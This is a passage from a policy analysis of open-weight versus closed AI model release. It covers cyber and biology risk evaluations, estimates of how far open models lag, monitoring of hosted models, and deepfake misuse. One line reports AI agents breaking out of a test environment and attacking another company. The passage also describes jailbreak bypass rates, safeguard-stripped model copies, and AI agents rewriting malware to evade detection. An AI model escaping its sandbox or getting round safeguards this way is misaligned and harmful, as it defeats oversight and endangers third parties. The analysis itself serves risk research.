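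The framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it cannot weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. Its results also go out of date. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software appeared the same month, and people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

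The assumption that better models would leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged looks much weaker than it did in 2024. But neither development proves that criminals are doing more damage with open models than they could with closed ones.

### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk to help justify publishing the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether a malicious person could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model with High capability in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

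In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They were simulating an adversary who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have trained such a model from scratch. They then compared the altered copies with three open Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High capability level.

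Even after the fine-tuning, gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3. In biology it was generally the most capable open model, usually by a small margin, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned copies did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the gpt-oss version that OpenAI published. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the added risk was minimal, and OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the model did not reach High.

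The study went further than most developers had gone, because it tested what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same fine-tuning, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, a weakness that counts in OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI chose the tests, the imagined attacker and the comparison models, and then judged its own release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. He also wants developers to specify the attacker before they test, since help that is useless to a state laboratory could make a great difference to an amateur.

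OpenAI's comparison with other open models becomes easier to pass each time a rival publishes a stronger one, whereas its High threshold stays fixed until OpenAI changes its policy. A developer that relied only on the comparison could publish almost any model, provided that another developer had just published one nearly as dangerous.

### How far open models lag behind

Several organisations now try to measure how long open models take to match closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looks for earlier closed models that perform about as well as a new open one and counts the months between the release dates. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI used 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from some that suited a technically minded beginner to others that called for more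 than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Together the tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The real lag might be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

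The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, combining the results of many tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from the difficulty of the problems solved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber capability. This put it about six months behind in general and four in cybersecurity. The strongest closed models were much further ahead. In a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

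Other estimates measure the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a general index and uses it to compare the best open and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made the same comparison with an index for cybersecurity alone. Lyptus Research used 291 cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier.

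| Source and date | Open model | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder, 2026 | Open models as a group | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
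| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General capability | 177 days |

The figures do not show open models steadily catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025, according to the summaries in its *Open-weight models*, and the lag had grown slightly by May 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk, but warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

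Well-known public tests may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. CAISI also found a larger gap on a test it had kept private, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, than on a public programming test, where the scores were 75.3% and 87.1%. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests.

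On some tasks, open models hardly lag behind closed ones. In November 2026 an Israeli company, A Security, had seven models look for flaws planted in web applications, and the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most, 93% per run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol among the closed models it beat, though neither was its maker's best. In simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

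These figures measure the gap between the best closed models and the best open model, which is the relevant gap for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that already makes the best open model has a much smaller lead over the next open model to match it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was better at cyberattacks, about six weeks later. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.2's level of skill at cyberattacks from the public for six weeks at most by withholding the model.

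### What a delay is worth

Even if an equivalent open model is certain to appear later, withholding a model delays the harms and benefits of open release. Suppose that publishing the weights would add harm of H and benefit of B each month, compared with offering only a closed version, and that an equivalent open model will appear after L months. Withholding then prevents harm of H × L and sacrifices benefit of B × L. Defenders may also use the time to prepare, which reduces the harm once the open model arrives. If the value of their preparations is D, the net value of withholding is (H − B) × L + D.

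The amounts in this table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | H per month | B per month | D | Value with a 5-month lag | Value with a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than benefit | 30 | 20 | 0 | +50 | +100 |
| More benefit than harm | 20 | 30 | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| More benefit than harm, useful preparations | 20 | 30 | 80 | +30 | −20 |

The lag alone cannot settle whether withholding is right. In the first two rows, doubling the lag doubles the gain or loss from withholding but does not change a gain into a loss or the reverse. In the third row, a longer lag makes withholding the wrong choice, because defenders finish their most valuable work early while the public goes on missing the benefits. A company that says "open models are only four months behind" has therefore explained how much its decision matters, but not whether it should withhold the model.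 The objection would succeed outright only if the lag were close to zero, since defenders would then have no time to do anything.

Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on what defenders achieved with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to 13 large American firms in April 2026. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part, the 13 disclosed about 120% more security flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain fell to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been better prepared than most firms to use the model.

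Disclosing a flaw protects no one until users receive the repair, and Lee's Firefox experiment shows that the repair itself can help an attacker in the meantime. Five months may also be plenty of time for a browser maker but far too little for a hospital with old equipment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

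The calculation's least realistic assumption is that rates are steady. Harm could be concentrated in the first weeks, before anyone has adapted, and benefits could grow as researchers build on one another's work. Rare disasters are a more serious problem. A 0.1% chance each month of a disaster costing $10 billion adds $10 million a month to H, which is enough to cancel the advantage of openness in the second row. A 1% chance adds $100 million and makes withholding clearly better. Nobody can measure probabilities that small with any confidence, so two careful people could agree about the lag and still reach opposite conclusions.

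### Small steps and first movers

Suppose nine developers in turn each publish a model that is 8% more useful to attackers than the best one already available. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after the ninth release attackers have tools twice as useful as those they started with. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one such increase. On a simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3, a month newer, reached step 17. Kimi K3 also completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

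Kimi K3 looked unremarkable beside the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test, those models gained complete control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published the model's weights soon afterwards. Kimi K3 then became part of the baseline for judging the marginal risk of other developers' models.

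The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for anyone to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no noticeable harm by itself. The comparison supports a common limit better than it supports one company stopping alone, because if eight of the nine developers carry on, the ninth has given up its own benefits and prevented very little.

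In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes some comfort in AI improving in small steps. He argues that before AI makes a terrorist a thousand times more effective, it will make one twice as effective, and that the first modest attack will frighten governments into acting. He admits that such attacks may be too rare, and progress too fast, for any warning to come in time. A ban after the first attack would stop the next release, but the weights the attacker used would still be in circulation.

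The objection also overlooks that what other developers release may depend on what the first one does. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. These are unproven allegations from people with no access to the companies' training records. If they are true, closed developers help others build substitutes for their models by selling access to them, and could lengthen the lag by offering their strongest models to fewer customers.

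One developer's decision to withhold a model may also encourage others to do the same, though the evidence for this is thin. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but it might have done so without any example from Anthropic or OpenAI. It is easier to see how one release encourages another, because once a company has published a model, the next can cite it to argue that its own release adds little, as OpenAI did with the three Chinese models.

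### Whether "others would do it" is an excuse

In ordinary life, people are usually not excused for contributing to a harm because someone else would have done the same. A chemist who sells poison to a man she knows is planning a murder cannot defend herself by saying that the shop next door would have sold it to him. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed scientist with a family to support, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more eagerly. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams thought this way of judging left out the importance of George's relation to his own actions and to what he cares about.

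Publishing a model is an ordinary and often useful act, unlike selling poison to a known murderer, and it would be wrong mainly because of the harm it adds. If an equivalent model really is about to appear, the release adds little harm, so replaceability bears on whether the developer does anything wrong in the first place. Someone who thinks it wrong to knowingly supply a dangerous tool, even when doing so makes no difference, will still object to the release, as George might.

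However, the strength of this defence depends on how good the prediction behind it is. A developer that relies on it should be able to name the likely replacement, say roughly when it will arrive and show that it will be as dangerous. In June 2026, Z.ai could have named Kimi K3, but a developer of the most capable closed models would have had to admit that its replacement was probably months away.

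### The unilateralist's curse

The prediction that somebody will release a model can be correct even when nobody should release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish what they know. If any one of them publishes, the information becomes public, so the scientist most optimistic about the consequences effectively decides for the whole group.

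Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one release is about 67%. With ten developers, it is about 89%.

Wrongly holding back rarely keeps a beneficial model from being released, because all five developers would have to make the same mistake. If each has a 20% chance of making it, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. When each can act alone, well-meaning developers as a group will therefore release too much far more often than too little.

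The 67% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but in practice they don't. They use many of the same public tests and read the same research, so if one misses a danger, the others may well miss it too. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be 20%, however many developers there were. If they shared a single verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 44%. They also watch one another, so a first release may persuade the rest that theirs would add little risk, while restraint by several companies could make a more optimistic one reconsider. A company may also understand the danger perfectly well and publish for the money, so not every release comes from a mistake of this kind.

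Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to the others' views, even when they disagree. If the five independent developers all followed a majority vote, a wrong release would need at least three of them to be mistaken, and the chance would fall from 67% to about 6%. Rival companies in different countries are unlikely to hold such a vote, but a single developer can still ask why others with equally capable models have kept the weights private, and recheck its own tests before publishing. If the others sell access to their models, their restraint is weaker evidence of danger, because they would have a reason to keep the weights private even if they thought release was safe.

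## How far closed release prevents misuse

Keeping the weights private reduces harm only if people who would misuse the model can't use the hosted version instead. Most closed models are available to any paying customer, so a criminal can usually sign up. The third premise of the argument for a special responsibility, that limiting access reduces harm, therefore depends on how a developer uses the control it keeps.

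### Safeguards on a server and in the weights

Suppose a man who wants to extort money from a clinic opens an account with the developer of a closed model and asks the model for attack code. The model may refuse, as the developer trained it to. If he rewords the request and the model complies, a separate program called a classifier may recognise the code and block the answer. If that fails, the developer's staff may notice suspicious activity on his account, close the account and warn the clinic. They can then improve the classifier so that the same trick fails for other customers. Any of these measures can fail, but he has to get past them all, and do so again whenever the developer changes them.

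Someone who downloads an open model to misuse it is limited only by the model's trained refusals and the gaps in its knowledge. AISI notes that open release leaves developers with fewer safeguards, especially in dual-use areas such as cybersecurity. A developer that hosts its model can sometimes tell an engineer from a thief by looking at the rest of the account's activity, whereas a trained refusal is based only on the conversation.

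Many users don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because somebody else already has. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards deliberately removed. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

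Removing safeguards matters more as models improve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the dangerous biochemical and cyber capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with safeguards in place and after removing them. The difference grew with model size, since weak models have little dangerous skill for refusals to block. Both model families are now old, but if the pattern still holds, removing refusals from a current model would expose considerably more dangerous capability.

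### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, compared Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. The two models were only a few months apart in capability, so the main difference for a would-be attacker was how readily each model helped.

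GLM-5.2 did somewhat better in the US government's tests. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like these, which would explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals. GLM-5.2 seems to have refused when the user's bad intentions were obvious, so its refusals are a weak defence against users who hide their intentions.

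CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with all the protections ordinary customers encounter, including classifiers. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training, because Z.ai could add classifiers to its own service too. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so its figures are a lower limit on how much help a determined user could get. Z.ai published no safeguard results for the model and does not seem to have replied publicly to SaferAI or CAISI.

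Anthropic judged the next version, GLM-5.3, more harshly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 was also more dangerous than its predecessor. Kumari recounts that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, against 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing.

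Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if a comparable open model is dangerous. Anthropic also chose the attacks used in the test, on which its own models did well. OpenAI has a similar interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Others have tested GLM-5.3's skill independently. CAISI assessed the model in September and ranked it ahead of other open models in cybersecurity. The testing company Irregular found that it could carry out attacks with several stages, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. But Anthropic measured the bypass rates itself. Those rates matter mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, since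 anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

Before publishing the weights, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. But according to Axios, it had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise. The precautions gave some defenders a head start but did not remove this skill from the published model.

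### Whether monitoring deters attackers

A hosted model might discourage attackers even when it fails to refuse them, because the provider keeps a record of their requests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers who used closed models had to create fake accounts, talk the model into helping, and accept that investigators might later read everything they had typed, exposing their methods and targets. He believes these obstacles and risks limited how much attackers used AI, and that GLM-5.2 removed them because a gang could run the model privately on eight processors in a warehouse. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware.

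Saxe gives no measurements, and Anthropic's records show that some serious attackers were not deterred. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude at every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

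Someone who uses another person's account also has less to fear from monitoring. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

The same cases support the other part of Saxe's argument, that a record exposes attackers once someone examines it. Anthropic could reconstruct the Russian group's targets and tools in detail, and it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. It also used the cases to improve its safeguards. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, nobody else would have had those records. Closed release may therefore do more to shorten an attack and help victims afterwards than to prevent the first break-in.

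Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation. This could mean that the models' stronger safeguards worked or that skilled attackers avoided detection, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation. Anthropic describes the cases it published as its most notable, not as typical, so they can't show how common misuse is. Its records would also contain no trace of attackers who stayed away because of the monitoring.

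Attackers use open models too. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also offers a hosted service, so the finding does not by itself show that the hackers chose the model for its openness. Comparing the 14 countries with Anthropic's list of victims is not useful either, because Anthropic can search its own logs, while investigators of a privately run model have to work from whatever the attacker left on the victims' computers. A low count of attacks with open models could therefore mean that others went unnoticed.

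Saxe favours hosted models but not restricted access. He thinks that because the developer can monitor a hosted model, it should let many more defenders use its best one, even if some attackers get in too. Refusals can obstruct defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during an attack on its systems in July after a commercial model refused to help.

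Closed models can also be made to give harmful answers. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., 2026) found worst-case safety rates below 6% when testers tried to provoke such answers, and most of the models in the report were closed. Keeping weights private also offers no protection when the developer's own tests go wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, with no malicious customer involved.

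### Sexual deepfakes

The clearest evidence that developers' choices affect misuse concerns sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed model. It filtered sexual content from the training data, blocked requests that named celebrities, and suspended suspicious users. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports no known successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers did get some sexual content out of it. Versions of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making sexual deepfakes.

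Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video. They picked ten popular families of open video models and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, on the model-sharing site Civitai, and on an archive of Civitai's material. Two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums but only 40% on the general ones. Nvidia's Cosmos accounted for 6% of the general results and less than 0.1% of the sexual ones. Nvidia was the only one of the developers to publish an account of tests for sexual content. But it built Cosmos for robotics, so the model may not have appealed to users of the sexual forums anyway.

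The study counts sexual videos of all kinds, assuming that a model popular for those is also popular for deepfakes of real people. All ten model families it covered were open, so their shares don't measure how much abuse comes from closed models. Kamachee and colleagues also ran the Reddit searches for Grok Imagine, a closed generator whose owner, xAI, deliberately allows sexual content. Relative to the open models, it appeared less often in sexual forums than in general ones. Weeks later, in late December 2025, users began misusing Grok's image-editing feature to undress people in photographs. It produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour.

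Grok shows that keeping a model's weights private does little to prevent misuse when the developer doesn't want to use its control. But xAI could still change or withdraw the feature, and public anger could push it to do so.

Some people argue that safeguards on new models are pointless because unsafe models are already public. Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles deter many people, particularly in a field where a large share of the offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on online piracy that found removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the files.

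A weakness of the comparison is that one skilled person can turn an open model into an app that undresses people in photographs, which thousands of unskilled people can then use. Dozens of such apps exist. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Obstacles to misuse work best when they also stop the people who build tools for others, but those people are the hardest to stop once a model's weights are public.

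### Making open weights harder to misuse

A safeguard can survive the publication of a model's weights only if it is built into the model. The most promising one so far is removing dangerous material from the training data, because a user then has to train the model in a dangerous skill rather than recover one it already has.

Stability AI tried this with sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion by counting the sexual images on Civitai made with each, and the versions users had fine-tuned to make such images.

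| Version | Sexual content in training data | Sexual images found | Sexual fine-tuned models | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, August 2022 | Largely unfiltered | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x, November 2022 | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL, July 2023 | Not disclosed | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Much of the fall from 37,075 sexual models to 186 happened because users had largely abandoned the filtered version for every purpose. Dividing these counts by the ratios of sexual to non-sexual models gives about 76,000 non-sexual models for version 1.x and only about 930 for 2.x. Complaints on Reddit suggest that users left partly because version 2.x lacked sexual content and was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The drop in the ratio, from 0.49 to 0.20, is a better measure of what filtering achieved. Filtering can drive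 users to unfiltered models. Version 1.x was still available to anyone who preferred it, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual content with SDXL.

Filtering also has to be thorough. Alibaba says it filtered all of Wan's training data for sexual content, yet Wan became a popular tool for making such content. The company has not explained how the filter worked and did not reply to Kamachee and colleagues.

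The results are better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material, far more than models that had learned it and then received safety training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection if a user can supply the right documents. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

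Another approach is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, arranged training so that text on a chosen subject changed only a reserved group of weights. A developer could then train one model instead of two, deleting those weights from the published copy and keeping the complete version on its own servers for approved users. The method also worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabeled, which is likely with trillions of words to sort. The researchers deleted the knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring it took seven times as many training steps as it did after a conventional method of making a finished model forget. But ordinary biology was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and seven times as much retraining may still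 be easy for a well-funded attacker.

Cybersecurity knowledge is harder to remove from a model, because attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its measured skill after similar treatment. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material from training is a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Removing enough programming knowledge to make a model harmless would also remove most of its commercial value.

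A developer can find out how well any method works only by attacking the model as a hostile user would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. None of the ten video developers reported testing its model after harmful fine-tuning.

### Where limiting access helps most

Closed release offers real but temporary protection against cyberattacks. The developer can interrupt an attack, preserve evidence and improve its defences, though state groups and professional criminals still get past them often enough to do serious damage. The protection is greatest for skills that no open model yet has. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, a developer with an equally capable model could still stop its own customers from using it for attacks, but an attacker it banned could switch to GLM-5.3.

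Biological misuse should be the strongest case for limiting access. Relatively few legitimate users need the most dangerous details, so a developer could check the identities of the researchers who do and refuse everyone else. A ban or a refusal might also be enough to stop an amateur who lacks the skill to alter a model. But the evidence measures the models' answers, not what people manage to do with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

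The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of Beam, compares this November 2026 open model with 12 others on biology tests and concludes that it would have only a limited effect on the risk of biological weapons. Like OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, this shows at most that one more open release adds little risk. For a closed model that is clearly better at biology than all of these models, keeping the weights private is a sensible precaution, even though nobody has measured the benefit.

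The best opportunity to prevent sexual deepfakes through closed release has probably passed, at least for still images. Models good enough for abuse are already on people's own computers, and the harm does not require the best model available. A developer of a new image generator can avoid adding to the problem, but keeping the weights private will not do much to reduce it. Video is less settled because realism is still improving quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that it found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 than in 2024. A company about to publish a better video model can still reduce misuse by filtering its training data, or by keeping the model on its own servers and enforcing its rules there.

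## The argument that responsible developers should release openly

Closed release has drawbacks for people who would never misuse a model. A hospital has to send its records to another company's servers, a researcher cannot look inside the model, and every user depends on the developer's continued permission. Supporters of open release think these drawbacks are so serious that a responsible developer should usually publish the weights.

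The case for open release consists of several arguments, and one can apply to a release when the others do not. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) group the benefits under oversight, research, wider use and the spread of power. Some of them work for Z.ai, which has an interest in open release, and the others work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They still accept that these benefits do not settle whether a developer should publish any particular frontier model.

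### Spreading power beyond a few firms

Some advocates of open release argue that publishing weights reduces the power of the few companies with the best closed models. They predict that businesses and public services will come to depend on advanced AI, and that these companies will then dictate prices and terms. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, warned of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their tools from a handful of firms.

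Evidence on prices supports part of this argument. OpenRouter, a website that sells access to many open and closed models, handles about 1% of world spending on running AI models. The researchers Nagle and Yue followed its traffic from May to September 2025. According to MIT Sloan, closed models accounted for almost 80% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) and nearly 96% of the revenue. Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models cost on average six times as much as competing open models. Most customers were evidently willing to pay much more for better performance, convenience or a familiar name.

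That may be changing. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz later put the open share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1%. The two counts may classify models differently, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so neither figure describes the whole market. But the figures suggest that open models can quickly take business from closed ones once users think the open models are good enough.

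Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs its developer has neglected, such as support for a language with few speakers. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. Nobody knows how many of these versions have any users, so the counts measure activity better than influence.

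It is harder to say how much power open release moves. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it and govern it. In their view, open release helps most with development and least with governance. Programmers can change what a published model does, but the public gains no say over whether the company builds the next one. The company may even gain influence, because it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that when a company keeps its data and code private, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Several strong open models from different developers would spread power much better than one model that everybody uses.

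### Independent study of models

People who want open weights for research assume that outsiders should be able to check developers' claims, that a hosted service does not let them do so adequately, and that enough outsiders have the skill and computing power to use the weights.

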